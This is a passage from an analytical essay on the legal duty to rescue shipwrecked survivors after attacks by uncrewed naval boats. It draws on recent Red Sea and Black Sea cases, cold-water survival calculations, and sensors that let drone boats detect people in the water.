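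The attack on the *Eternity C* is the worst of the merchant cases. The Houthis began attacking the ship on 7 July 2025 with uncrewed boats and with speedboats whose crews fired rocket-propelled grenades, and it sank on 9 July. No navy reached the crew. Private security companies hired by the ship's operator rescued ten people from the sea, some of whom had been in the water for about two days. A search that stopped at the average survival time would have missed those people. However, the Red Sea is very warm in July, and people in the North Atlantic would not have survived that long.

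The Houthis picked up most of the others. They called this a rescue and said they had given the sailors medical care, while the American embassy for Yemen accused them of kidnapping. Both descriptions may be partly right. The law requires taking people out of the sea, and some of the sailors might otherwise have drowned. But the Houthis then held these civilians from a neutral ship for nearly five months, until December 2025, which is hard to describe as care for the shipwrecked. An armed group that collects survivors also needs a quick way to hand them over. The sailors eventually left through Oman.

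The crew of the *Magic Seas*, which the same group had attacked in the same sea the day before, fared much better. They abandoned ship, and a passing merchant vessel took all 22 people to Djibouti.

Ukrainian boats hit two tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off Turkey on 28 November 2025. Ukrainian security officials claimed the attack and said the ships belonged to the fleet that carries Russian oil in breach of sanctions. The *Kairos* burned, and Turkish rescue boats rescued its 25 crew. The crew of the *Virat* were unhurt and stayed aboard. The *Kairos* was within about thirty nautical miles of a coast with a well-equipped rescue service, so Ukraine could reasonably have expected help to arrive. That defence would be stronger if Ukraine had also told the Turkish authorities that people were in danger.

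Such attacks became more frequent in 2026. gCaptain's *Ukraine Hit Two Large Russia-Linked Oil Tankers in Black Sea* (2026) reported in July that Ukrainian naval drones had struck two more ships as both sides widened their attacks at sea. A day later, two drones damaged the tanker *Nordic Zenith* near an oil terminal off Russia's coast, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Attacked by Drone in the Black Sea* (2026). The terminal's operator blamed nobody and did not specify whether they were aerial drones or uncrewed boats, so the table cannot include the case. It still shows how much rescue depends on which vessels are nearby. Vessels serving the terminal took off 13 of the crew, and nine others chose to stay on board.

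The *Aframax Rio* caught fire off Sochi in October. According to The Straits Times' *Russia says tanker crew rescued in Black Sea after attack* (2026), Russia's transport ministry blamed an unmanned vessel and reported that emergency crews had rescued all 23 people aboard, without injuries. In The New Indian Express' *All 23 Indian crew rescued after Ukraine drone attack* (2026), the French news agency AFP attributed the attack to Ukraine and reported that the blaze was too fierce for firefighters to tackle. The account of the rescue comes from the Russian ministry, but a false report would have been difficult to sustain because the sailors were all Indian citizens and India's government would soon have asked where they were.

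Merchant crews are the best-documented survivors because shipowners, insurers and the sailors' home governments all count them. Navies may keep their losses secret, so sailors from warships are harder to trace, and the table probably over-represents good outcomes. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for int'l action to address threats to maritime shipping* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 3 December 2026 that attacks and crossfire had killed several dozen seafarers that year. His figure covers every kind of weapon, and he gave no breakdown.

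### Who does the rescuing

The people who reached survivors in these nine attacks came from the victims' own forces, coastal rescue services, merchant ships, a third country's navy and private companies. The Houthis were the only attackers to take anyone aboard, and they had crewed boats at the scene. No attacker's uncrewed boat picked up a survivor, and no attacker is known to have used one to guide rescuers.

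Geography explains much of this. The Black Sea and the Red Sea are narrow and busy, and ships there are seldom more than a few hours from a port or another vessel. Several of the attacks took place within sight of land. But after the Houthis attacked the *Eternity C*, private teams took two days to recover ten of the 25 people aboard, so a navy could not cite the *Kairos* or the *Magic Seas* as proof that somebody always comes. No well-documented attack yet resembles the first section's example of a corvette sunk far from land and from any crewed ship. Nobody can tell from attacks near busy coasts how many of the corvette's seventy survivors would live.

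The attackers also leave the danger and expense of rescue to others. A merchant captain who turns towards a burning ship takes his crew into an area where someone has just used explosive boats, usually with no assurance that the attackers won't hit his ship too. Coastal states pay for the search and may be left with the survivors, as Sri Lanka was after the *Dena* sank. None of this proves a breach of Article 18, but it does mean that the attackers have had this help while contributing almost nothing to it.

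### The rescue off Oman

One uncrewed boat has carried survivors to safety, but it belonged to their own side and played no part in putting them in the water. In June 2026, during an uneasy ceasefire between the United States and Iran, an American Apache helicopter with two crew was patrolling near the Strait of Hormuz to protect merchant ships. *Iranian drone nearly killed US Apache pilots near Hormuz, reignited war* (Ben Ari, 2026) relays a reconstruction by *The Wall Street Journal* that relied on American officials. An Iranian one-way drone exploded directly in front of the helicopter. The blast broke off part of its infrared equipment, which fell on the pilot's legs and scorched his flight suit. After the helicopter hit the water, the two men pushed out what was left of the canopy and jumped clear of the rotor blades seconds before it sank.

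The two Apache crewmen floated for about two hours. Task Force 59, the US Navy unit that tests uncrewed craft in the Middle East, sent a Corsair, the 24-foot boat described in the first section. Space War's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reported that an operator steered it remotely. The boat had no crew to pull the men in, so they climbed aboard and clung to its superstructure, according to New Atlas' *Historic drone rescue of Apache crew points to future of recovery missions*. It carried them to another point on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East, reported that both men were in stable condition.

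Accounts agree that the rescue came two hours after the crash but differ on when each happened. CENTCOM's wording puts the rescue at 7:33 p.m. on 8 June in Washington, or 3:33 a.m. on 9 June in Oman. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (2026) gives that as the time of the crash, and Novelly also puts the crash at around 7:30. A Reuters report in MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) puts it at about 3 a.m. local time. The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots* puts it at about 1:30 a.m., which fits CENTCOM's wording almost exactly, since two hours later is 3:30.

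The time of the crash matters for judging what the boat can do. If the crash came at 1:30, the Corsair found the two men in full darkness, but if it came at 3 or 3:33, the boat reached them around sunrise, when swimmers are much easier to find. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* suggests that the boat's all-direction day and night sensors probably helped. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* makes a similar guess about the boat's software for spotting and tracking objects. Nobody has published how much the software did and how much the operator did, or whether the men had a beacon. Until someone does, the rescue is poor evidence that a boat can find survivors on its own.

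Accounts of the cause also differed. CENTCOM first said it was under investigation, and Novelly noted that the US Army had already been looking into a transmission fault in some Apaches. President Trump said that Iran had shot the helicopter down. Within a day, CENTCOM also blamed Iran, describing American strikes on the country as a response to the downing (Al-Monitor, 2026). An American official told Axios that an Iranian drone had hit the helicopter but that it was unclear whether Iran intended this. Iran denied targeting it. According to the reconstruction that Ben Ari relays, remains of the drone were lodged in the aircraft. That would rule out a simple mechanical failure, but the account comes from unnamed officials on one side and does not establish what Iran intended.

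The duty to rescue does not depend on the cause of a shipwreck. If an Iranian drone did bring the helicopter down, Iran, too, owed the two men a search, though the drone's operators may not have known that they had hit anything.

The rescue shows that a small boat with no rescue role can carry people. According to TWZ, the Corsairs in pictures from Saronic, the boat's maker, are fitted mainly for surveillance, with cameras and a radar on a mast. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, called the boat's part in the rescue a "surprise" and told AFP that such craft are not necessarily equipped to do this. Captain Tim Hawkins, CENTCOM's spokesman, said the Corsair was the closest and quickest asset. He added that the Navy had practised the scenario in exercises, but "not quite necessarily like this". Saronic claims the Corsair can loiter at sea for more than 50 days. A boat that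 spends weeks on patrol has a fair chance of being the nearest craft when someone goes into the water.

The boat was also a cheap and safe way to reach them. ABC News cites a market researcher's estimate that a Corsair costs about $1.2 million. When Iran shot down an American fighter earlier in the year, rescuing its two crew took dozens of aircraft and hundreds of people, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). That rescue was over defended land, so the comparison is loose, but the boat put no rescuer within range of Iranian fire until the helicopter came to a place its commanders had chosen. A navy with a Corsair beside two or three survivors can no longer say that such a boat is unable to take anyone aboard.

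The airmen were easy to rescue, however. There were only two of them, well within what a Corsair can carry. Both were conscious and strong enough to climb onto the uncrewed boat without help and hold on while it moved. Many sailors from a burning corvette could not do that. Stars and Stripes points out that a robot is of limited use to severely injured people without medics, and that some rescues need a large force to secure the area. The sea was also warm, and two hours in cold water might have left both men too weak to climb, or killed them.

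The boat also depended on other forces. It took the men to where a helicopter could collect them, and a navy with no crewed ship or aircraft within reach would have had nowhere to take them. Task Force 59 also had a working control link, which an enemy might have jammed.

The two airmen were also on the same side as the boat, so they had good reason to swim towards it. A Russian sailor whose ship had just been sunk by three Maguras could not know that a fourth, coming slowly towards his raft, had orders to help him.

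## Planning an attack and acting after it

That Russian sailor could trust the fourth Magura only if someone had arranged to tell him about it, by loudspeaker or through his own side. Nobody makes such arrangements while the boats are approaching their target. It can take hours or days to find out which rescue centre covers a stretch of sea or who can get a message to the enemy, and people in cold water do not have that long. Much of what an attacker can do for survivors therefore depends on what its staff did before the launch, a period that Article 18 doesn't mention.

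### Whether planners are on notice

Longworth and Dalman make the most direct legal argument for preparing, which is that assessing a target puts planners on notice that there will be survivors to provide for. One step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner can establish that a frigate is a lawful target without asking how many people are aboard. The proportionality rule does make planners think about people, since it forbids an attack if the incidental harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. But according to the ICRC's casebook, only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts. An attacker may target a frigate's crew directly, so a crew of 150 adds nothing to the calculation, and a lawyer could properly approve the attack without the file mentioning the crew's size.

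The argument holds if it rests on what planners know rather than on the legal assessment. Planners who send uncrewed boats against a frigate know that it has people aboard. A party that must act with due diligence after an engagement can therefore hardly claim that it did not expect survivors.

The argument is also consistent with the proportionality rule. Proportionality helps to decide whether an attack may go ahead, and Article 18 governs what the parties owe the enemy crew once they are in the water and out of the fight. It follows that being on notice can't by itself make an attack on a warship unlawful. If planners had to cancel whenever no rescuer was available, that crew would count in the decision to attack after all. Longworth and Dalman ask only for "sufficient preparations", so a navy that has prepared what it reasonably can may still sink the frigate.

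It is different when there are civilians aboard. Suppose a tanker carrying fuel for the enemy fleet is a lawful target and has 23 civilian crew. Their expected deaths count, including deaths from cold and drowning. A good rescue plan lowers that number, so it can affect whether the attack is lawful at all. (The treaty basis for this is thinner at sea than on land. States could not agree how far Additional Protocol I's rules on attacks should cover naval warfare, and its Article 49 mostly confines them to attacks that may affect civilians on land. At sea the rule rests mainly on custom.)

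The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual defines collateral casualties as "civilians or other protected persons", and shipwrecked sailors are protected persons. The sensible reading is that this wording covers people who are already shipwrecked when the attacker plans the next attack, but not the frigate's crew, many of whom the attack itself will shipwreck and who may then die. If it covered the crew, every wounded soldier would by the same logic be a collateral casualty of the shot that wounded him, and armies could attack very little. According to the ICRC's casebook, an attacker must include people who are already shipwrecked in the proportionality assessment.

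When uncrewed boats attack in waves, the staff has to repeat the proportionality assessment between waves. The frigate's 150 sailors don't count in the assessment before the first wave, but once they are in the water, they count in any decision to attack a supply ship that has stopped among them.

Another objection is that the Article 18 duty begins only "after each engagement", so it can't require anything earlier. Longworth and Dalman partly avoid this by also relying on the duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, which applies at all times. They could have added Article 46 of the Second Convention, which requires each party, acting through its commanders-in-chief, to ensure the detailed execution of the preceding articles and to provide for unforeseen cases. That comes close to a planning duty for headquarters, though it doesn't specify how much planning is enough. At a minimum,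 it should mean that the boats leave with orders about survivors and that somebody on watch knows whom to alert.

The table lists the steps in order. Where the law is unsettled, the middle column gives the better-supported view.

| Step | What the law requires | What good practice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many people may enter the water | An estimate of civilian casualties | An estimate for everyone aboard |
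| Find out who could reach them | No express rule, though due diligence probably covers a basic check | Travel times for each ship and aircraft, checked again on the day |
| Arrange for rescuers | Orders about survivors and a means of raising the alarm, probably | A ship or aircraft moved closer |
| Prepare messages | No express rule | Drafts for the rescue centre, nearby ships and the enemy |
| Keep sensors on the scene | Yes, where possible, as part of the search | Fuel held back for the purpose |
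| Pass on positions | Yes, where possible, and as precisely as possible | Updates until rescuers take over |
| Stay clear of rescuers | Yes | A stated distance, and no jamming nearby |
| Do not attack survivors | Yes, always, unless they go on fighting | A written order, issued before the launch |
| Record why more was not done | No express rule in the Convention | A log made at the time |

### Before the launch

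The estimate should cover everyone aboard, since a landing ship with a crew of 87 may also be carrying several hundred soldiers. Button, a retired US Coast Guard search and rescue official, notes in *Search and Rescue and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* (2026) that a warship can take only a limited number of survivors and that a large sinking could leave hundreds or thousands in need of help. A range, with a guess at how many people will have time to reach a raft, is more useful than a single number.

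Planners can look up some of what they need to know about who could reach survivors. The 1979 convention on maritime search and rescue divides the oceans into regions, each with a state responsible for coordinating rescues through a rescue coordination centre. A planner can therefore identify the right centre and test its telephone number days in advance. Button points out that a centre may know of ships and aircraft that a warring party doesn't, including merchant ships passing through. He also warns that it is hard to weigh the danger to civilian rescuers against the needs of the people in the water.

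The picture of nearby shipping may also be wrong. Merchant ships broadcast their positions automatically, but IMRF's *Navigating the Complexities of Armed Conflict at Sea* reports that in a war these signals and satellite navigation are vulnerable to jamming and spoofing (false signals). A planner's screen may show no ships because his own side is jamming their signals.

A planner can't tell a foreign rescue centre about an attack in advance without risking the surprise, which makes it difficult to arrange rescuers. A navy can move its own ship or put its own helicopter on standby without telling outsiders why. For all other rescuers, the planner can only prepare the alert and decide who will send it and when. It is usually best to send it when the target begins to sink, because waiting for a complete damage report uses up time that the survivors need.

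The message itself should be short:

- the position, the time at which it was accurate, and the direction in which people are drifting
- roughly how many people there are, and how many are in rafts
- hazards such as burning oil or an armed boat that has not exploded
- a promise not to attack rescuers, with its limits in time and area
- a way to reach someone who can answer questions

The format of the position matters. In 2012 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) amended the international search and rescue manual, IAMSAR, to recommend degrees, minutes and decimal minutes for latitude and longitude. Military staffs often use grid references, and a tired clerk converting one to the other can be off by several miles. A translation into the languages of the nearest coast is also worth preparing.

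### Neutral ships, lifeboats and local truces

Three provisions of the Second Convention bear on bringing in other rescuers, and planners need to know what each one can't do.

An appeal to the "charity" of neutral ships under Article 21 can carry more than moral force, because peacetime treaties oblige a master who is in a position to help. Button quotes the Newport Manual's view that these treaties give way to the Second Convention only between enemies, so the duty to help stays in force between neutrals, and between a warring party and a neutral. This is one expert group's answer to a disputed question, but it gives the attacker a good reason to appeal even to a master who might not help out of charity.

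A ship that answers a call to rescue survivors gains protection, including freedom from capture for carrying them. But the parties to the conflict may still capture it for earlier breaches of neutrality, such as carrying weapons for the enemy, unless they promise not to. A master whose ship has committed such a breach will therefore want that promise before turning towards the wreck, so the prepared message should include it if the staff has authority to give it.

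Article 27 protects small craft that a state or an officially recognised lifeboat institution uses for coastal rescue. The parties must respect them "so far as operational requirements permit". Demeyere and colleagues explain that this was a compromise, because in 1949 rescue craft were small, fast and hard to identify, and governments suspected them of gathering intelligence. A commander with good operational reasons may therefore keep lifeboats out of an area for a time, which would be harder to do with a hospital ship. The commander may not attack them unless they become military objectives.

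The markings are a particular problem for drone boats. Rescue craft should be white with large red crosses or another protective emblem, but a thermal camera measures heat and may not show a painted cross at all. Demeyere and colleagues stress that the markings signal protection but do not create it, so an operator who can't see a cross still can't assume that a small boat heading for the rafts is a target. Article 43 encourages the parties to agree on modern methods of identifying hospital ships, and Demeyere and colleagues see no reason they couldn't do the same for rescue craft. The original rule also required a state to notify the enemy of its rescue craft ten days before using them, but Protocol I dropped that condition for the states that have joined it.

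Article 27 does not protect warships. Button states that a warship picking up survivors remains a lawful target, because it is not a marked craft that does only rescue work. A navy that plans to send its own frigate to collect enemy sailors therefore needs an agreement that the enemy will hold its fire.

Under Article 18's second paragraph, whenever circumstances permit, the parties "shall conclude local arrangements" to bring the wounded and sick out of a besieged or encircled area by sea, and to let medical and religious staff in. Longworth and Dalman propose extending this obligation to areas where armed uncrewed boats are attacking. This would go beyond the current text, which is about sieges and mentions the wounded and sick but not the shipwrecked. No extension seems necessary, however, if explosive boats have closed a port that the enemy also surrounds on land. Such a port is an encircled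 area in any ordinary sense, so the paragraph applies to it as written.

Elsewhere, commanders can still choose to make a truce for rescue. A workable truce would set an area and an end time, list the rescue vessels, and specify where each side's uncrewed craft will be.

### A frigate 120 nautical miles out

Suppose uncrewed boats sink a frigate 120 nautical miles from the nearest port, in water at 8°C. All 150 crew get off alive, but none of them reaches a raft. A ship and a helicopter leave the port as soon as the attacker raises the alarm.

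The ship travels at 28 knots and arrives after about 4.3 hours. The helicopter flies at 140 knots and arrives after 51 minutes, but it can lift only ten people at a time, so it needs fifteen loads. Even if hoisting people and refuelling took no time, it would pick up the last ten nearly 25 hours after the sinking.

The IMO's 2012 text estimates that half of normally clothed people survive about one hour in water at 5°C, two hours at 10°C and six hours at 15°C. Interpolating linearly between the figures for 5°C and 10°C gives about 1.6 hours at 8°C. IMO's *Guidance on the Use of the Graph at Figure N.14* (2013) explains that search planners have generally multiplied such a figure by three to allow for people who survive longer than most. That gives 4.8 hours, so the ship would arrive when few of the sailors, if any, were still alive.

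The table compares that with two other plans. It leaves out hoisting, refuelling and preparation, so the helicopters look better than they would in practice.

| Plan | First arrival | Collected when half would have died (1 h 36 min) | Collected when the ship from port arrives (4 h 17 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship from port | 4 h 17 min | Nobody | Starting |
| One helicopter | 51 min | 10 | 20, and arriving for a third load |
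| Four helicopters | 51 min | 40 | 80, and arriving for a third load |
| Ship waiting 40 nautical miles away | 1 h 26 min | The first few | Everyone still alive whom it can find |

Hoisting time would change these numbers considerably. According to the IMO text, rescuers should lift people horizontally if they may have hypothermia, because lifting them upright can cause cardiac arrest. If each lift takes four minutes, lifting ten people takes forty minutes, and a single helicopter doesn't return for its second load until about 3 hours 14 minutes after the sinking.

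The survival figures are rough. Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid (2024), in *Computational insights into survival durations and prehospital interventions in accidental cold-water immersion*, modelled how the body cools and found an average survival time of 111 minutes in salt water at 5°C, nearly twice the manual's one hour. Extending their trend to 8°C gives a little over two hours, and the ship from port would still arrive later than that.

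Others will die much sooner than either figure suggests. The marine insurer Gard's *Maximising the chances of survival in cold water* (2024) estimates that there may be less than 15 minutes to rescue someone before they become unresponsive. The IMO's 2013 guidance attributes many early deaths to cold shock, which leads to drowning or heart problems. A helicopter from the port cannot reach these people in time, so only something already at the scene could help them, such as an uncrewed boat that could release a raft.

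The assumption that nobody reaches a raft matters more than any other. Frigates carry rafts, and the IMO's survival times do not apply to people who have got out of the water. A ship arriving after 4.3 hours may therefore save nearly all of the crew if most are in rafts, but will mainly recover bodies if most are in the water. Specialised insulating clothing can multiply survival time by two to ten, although half a litre of water inside a suit can cut its insulation by 30 per cent.

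A planner could therefore look for ways to get rafts to the scene quickly. A patrol aircraft flying at 250 knots would arrive in 29 minutes and could drop several rafts. It would not pick anyone up, but people who managed to climb into a raft could wait there for the ship. In this example, one aircraft with rafts and one ship would probably save more lives than four helicopters, and the aircraft would only need to stay over the wreck for a few minutes.

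Article 18 requires the attacker to send the alert, and to send the aircraft too if it is available and can fly there without major risk. It is much less certain whether the attacker had to station a ship 40 nautical miles off beforehand. A coastal force with no ships or aircraft can only raise the alarm, so speed matters most. The helicopter needs 51 of the 96 minutes, so if the alert goes out 45 minutes late, about half of the people in the water will be dead before the first one is lifted out.

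The IMO text recommends searching for six hours in water at 5°C and twelve at 10°C, which implies roughly nine and a half at 8°C. Far from shore, it advises searching for up to ten times the 50 per cent survival time, or about sixteen hours at 8°C, because people offshore are more likely to have protective clothing or a raft.

### After the sinking

A boat left over after an attack can keep its camera on the people in the water only if the staff has planned for enough fuel. A boat that reaches its target with twenty minutes of fuel can't watch anyone for 4.3 hours. Sending one boat with a smaller warhead and more fuel, purely to observe, would be good practice. The commander might want such a boat anyway, to see whether the attack had worked.

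Once rescuers arrive, the operator of an armed boat has to recognise them and keep the boat clear, which requires a good enough picture and a reliable link. If the link is likely to fail, the boat should be programmed before it leaves to move away from the rafts when that happens, not towards the nearest large vessel.

An enemy warship may also come to collect its own sailors. It is a lawful target, as Button says, and a commander with a second wave of boats may be tempted to attack it. If the ICRC's casebook is right, the survivors on its deck and in the water around it count in the proportionality assessment, and at some point they will outweigh the value of sinking the ship. A small patrol boat with sixty rescued men aboard is probably past that point, but a cruiser may not be. In either case, holding fire until the warship has finished and left the rafts is the better practice. Waiting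 gives up less military advantage than it seems to, because there may be another chance to attack the ship on its way home.

A separate order should cover jamming. An attacker often jams satellite navigation around a target to protect its own boats from aerial drones. If the jamming continues after the attack, the rescue helicopter may fly to the wrong place. A party that sends a precise position while jamming the navigation signals needed to reach it has arguably hindered the rescue, even if none of its boats went near.

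### What a position report gives away

Naval officers tend to object to position reports because a message can reveal the sender's position. The ICRC's 2017 Commentary makes allowance for security, but its passage on long-distance attacks and uncrewed systems, which Button quotes, warns that people acting for a party might conclude that no measures at all were possible. It says a trend toward that conclusion would "significantly imperil" the Convention's protection.

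The objection is mostly weak for a boat that an operator steers from shore. The report doesn't have to come from the boat, because a duty officer in the capital can telephone the rescue centre without revealing where the operators are. The call gives the position of the enemy's own ship, which the enemy will soon notice is missing.

The report can still reveal that the attacker is watching. If the first message gives the place of the sinking and later ones give the positions of the drifting rafts, the enemy will realise a camera is still there and may send a helicopter to destroy the boat. Losing an uncrewed boat puts nobody in danger, so this risk is a poor reason for silence. The reason is stronger if the boat carries equipment the enemy could capture and copy, or if finding it would expose other boats on their way to a target. To protect those other boats, the staff could send the first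 position at once and hold back the updates until they were clear.

Blurring the reported position is a worse compromise because it enlarges the search area. Rescuers have to search about 3 square nautical miles if the report is accurate to one nautical mile, but about 79 if the staff deliberately rounds the position so that it is accurate only to five nautical miles.

A submarine or a UUV that has to transmit from near the scene may have good reason to delay its alert, but the water temperature should affect how long it waits. Waiting an hour in the Red Sea in July probably causes few extra deaths. In the frigate example, the same delay would mean that the helicopter arrived 1 hour 51 minutes after the sinking, when more than half of the people in the water would already have died. Planners who know they will use a UUV in cold water could arrange for an aircraft, for instance, to detect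 the explosion from a distance and raise the alarm.

The enemy will wonder whether a rescue message is a trap. Luring rescuers with a false alarm to attack them would be treachery, which the law of war forbids. If a navy did this even once, probably nobody would believe its later messages.

### Attacking survivors and failing to collect them

On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs. Two people survived and clung to the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. Three months later the White House confirmed the second strike and defended it as lawful. Some members of Congress who watched the video saw two people in distress who could not go anywhere, while others thought the survivors were trying to right the boat and carry on.

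The strikes came from the air and did not involve uncrewed boats, but the case is useful because people often discuss two separate rules as one. The ICRC's casebook distinguishes the duty to respect the shipwrecked, which forbids attacking them, from the duty to protect them, which includes searching for and collecting them. Only the duty to protect them depends on what is possible.

If the aircraft over the wreckage could not pick anyone up, its crew would not have broken any rule by failing to lift the two people out of the sea, but they would still have had to report the survivors. If they had flown home and told nobody, they would have respected the ban on attacking survivors but probably failed in the duty to search. Firing again broke the ban on attacking survivors if the two people were out of the fight, whether or not a rescue was possible. Rescue was at least sometimes possible in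 that campaign, since American forces picked up two people after another strike in October 2025 and sent them home.

The main question is therefore whether the survivors were out of the fight. According to a commentary on international criminal law reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, wounded combatants gain protection immediately, "unless they continue fighting". The rule is meant to protect fighters who have stopped fighting but have not yet been captured. Trying to stay afloat, or to right a boat so as not to drown, is not fighting. Nor does a survivor lose protection just because his own side might rescue him and he might fight again later, since that is true of almost every sailor in a raft.

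The US government said that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and many lawyers rejected that claim. If they are right, the Second Geneva Convention did not apply, but the second strike is harder to defend. Outside armed conflict, a state may use lethal force only against an immediate threat to life, and two people holding on to wreckage are very unlikely to pose one.

Operators of uncrewed boats face a difficult case when a ship is crippled but still afloat and part of its crew is already in the water. If the crew has not surrendered and the ship can still fight, the ship remains a lawful target. But an underwater explosion can kill swimmers some distance away, so a second explosive boat may kill people whom the operator is forbidden to target. In the ICRC's view, the shipwrecked count in the proportionality assessment. The operator should at least consider approaching from the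 other side or waiting until they have drifted clear. If the ship is already sinking, a second hit gains almost nothing and is very hard to justify.

The plan should include a plainly worded order not to attack survivors, because the operator may have only seconds to decide whether a raft is a target. If the boat selects its own targets, its software also has to follow that order, which may be difficult because rafts are small, warm and close to the target ship.

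### Recording why more was not done

The Second Convention requires the parties to record details that help identify the people they collect and the dead, so that families can find out what happened. It does not require them to record why they failed to collect somebody. A closer model is the 1974 safety treaty for merchant shipping, which, as Button describes it, requires a master who can't help people in distress, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, to enter the reason in the ship's log.

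A navy could adopt the same habit without a change in the law. The entry should give the time, the number of people seen and the measures considered, with the reason for rejecting each. "Helicopter held back, two enemy aircraft within 30 miles, review at 04:30" gives a reason that an investigator can check against radar records, while "Rescue not possible" gives none.

Whoever makes the decision should record it at the time, because the legal test is what they knew then. If they write the entry a week later, they will include things they have learned since and may leave out inconvenient facts they knew at the time. Record-keeping is easier on uncrewed boats than on crewed ones because the control station already receives the video, the boat's position and every command. The staff needs to save those files before the next mission overwrites them, including those from the minutes after the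 explosion, when the operators may have stopped watching.

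## Designing uncrewed vessels that can help survivors

Planners can hold back fuel and draft messages, but rescue equipment such as a ladder has to be fitted to a boat before an attack. Sparrow and colleagues proposed three capabilities that designers could build in: detecting people in the water and reporting where they are, releasing life rafts and other flotation, and taking survivors aboard. They thought only the first could plausibly be required of an aerial drone. In 2017 they suspected that taking people aboard was not yet technically possible.

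Most armed boats already carry a camera and a radio. Adding a raft takes up payload, and making room for survivors is a much bigger change because it affects the vessel's size and layout.

### Detecting people and reporting their position

In the simplest arrangement, software scans the camera picture and marks anything that may be a person. An operator confirms the sighting, and the control station sends the position to headquarters. Two measures of the software's performance are recall, the share of the people present that it finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are people.

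Published detection scores vary widely. In *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) trained three detectors on public rescue videos filmed from drones, then tested them on 843 images from recordings not used in training. Two detectors used ordinary images, which the researchers blurred to imitate the long exposure a camera needs in poor light. The third used simulated data from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel and so blurs much less. The detectors found 22, 30 and 37 per cent of the people, and between 31 and 51 per cent of their alarms were correct. Without the added blur, the two ordinary detectors found only 32 and 38 per cent of the people.

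Judging by its scores, the event-camera detector raised about 330 false alarms in the 843 images, or one for every two or three images. Some of these may be boxes drawn slightly out of place around a real person. Missing people in single images matters less because a drone takes many images of the same stretch of water. Ten images would find almost everyone if each gave an independent 37 per cent chance of finding a person, but the misses are not independent. On one of the five test recordings, all three detectors scored close to zero throughout.

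Other tests look far better. In *Human detection in marine disaster search and rescue scenario*, Ponzini, Van Hamme and Martelli (2025) tested a system meant for uncrewed boats that combines a thermal camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. It reached 94.2 per cent recall and 93.5 per cent precision on a dataset they collected themselves. A commercial system called ZOE, which combines thermal and visible-light cameras, detected 97 per cent of cases in a 90-day certification trial with one false alarm a day, according to New Atlas' *New vision system trims the terror of "man overboard"*. But ZOE watches for people falling from the ship that carries it, so its cameras are close to the fall and already pointing the right way. An uncrewed boat has to find people who are already floating, some distance away, among wreckage.

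A small boat is also a poor place for a camera because it holds the camera so close to the water. If the camera is three metres above the water and the waves are a metre high from trough to crest and 25 metres long, the next crest hides a swimmer's head in a trough at any distance beyond about 50 metres. The head reappears on each crest, so software that follows a spot over time will do better than software that judges single images. From a drone 50 metres up, the same crest hides the head only beyond about 800 metres, so a boat that can launch a small aerial drone can search much better than a boat alone.

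Thermal cameras work in the dark but perform poorly in very thick fog. According to Ponzini and colleagues, a person's contrast in the thermal image drops by 20 to 60 per cent when visibility falls to 25 metres, and by up to 75 per cent at 15 metres. Smoke from burning fuel after a sinking can have the same effect, and spray on the lens produces false hot and cold spots. LiDAR can compensate for some of these problems, but only at short range. Ponzini and colleagues estimate that a common LiDAR sensor can detect a swimmer with raised arms at 30 to 80 metres, but can tell a head from floating debris only at 5 to 10 metres.

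Radar can work through fog and darkness, but waves reflect its signal much as a person does. The radar maker Navtech Radar reports that its boat-mounted sensor detected a swimmer at up to 250 metres on a river in Devon. The company also says the radar could tell a dummy from the surrounding clutter at up to 90 metres in a trial with the police on the Thames. Both results come from the company's own tests on sheltered water, so they probably show the best case.

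A transponder on the life jacket solves much of the problem, because it returns the radar signal at a different frequency from the one the waves reflect. Fraunhofer FHR's *Reliably Locating Shipwreck Survivors* describes a test in the Baltic in which a ship found a dummy at up to 600 metres with a battery-free transponder and at six kilometres with a battery-powered one. The system needs a second antenna on the ship and much more development. A larger limitation in war is that the survivors are usually enemy sailors wearing equipment issued by their own navy, so the attacker's boat won't detect them this way unless both sides adopt the same civilian standard. Designers can start with signals that already have a common standard. Merchant ships carry search-and-rescue transponders for their survival craft, and an uncrewed boat with the right radar or receiver could detect these.

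Collision-avoidance software will not necessarily detect people. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) includes a night-vision contest for uncrewed boats whose images have only two labels, "vessel" and "navigational object". A detector trained on those images has no category for a swimmer. A navy that wants its boats to detect survivors has to ask for this separately and pay for the training images, preferably of people in oil, in rafts and among debris.

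Modest sensors may be enough if the boat is already at the scene when a ship sinks. Suppose it searches at ten knots with a radar that detects people up to 90 metres away on either side, covering about one square nautical mile an hour. If survivors drift at up to half a knot, then an hour after the sinking they are within an area of about 0.8 square nautical miles, which the boat could search in about 50 minutes. After six hours the area is 36 times as large, and searching it would take more than a day. Knowing how people drift also helps. In a trial on Lake Ontario that *A^SAR* (2025) describes, researchers let a manikin drift for an hour, then used a drift model to plan a drone's route. The drone searched a strip about 185 metres wide and found the manikin in 150 seconds. In the simulations in *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), a drone that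 started 20 minutes after someone fell overboard succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, although the simulations did not include false alarms.

An uncrewed vessel can also report sea conditions. The US Coast Guard ran six 33-foot wind- and solar-powered boats on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). The boats measured wave height and water temperature, so rescue crews knew before leaving the pier what conditions a stranded person faced. Any report of survivors should include the water temperature.

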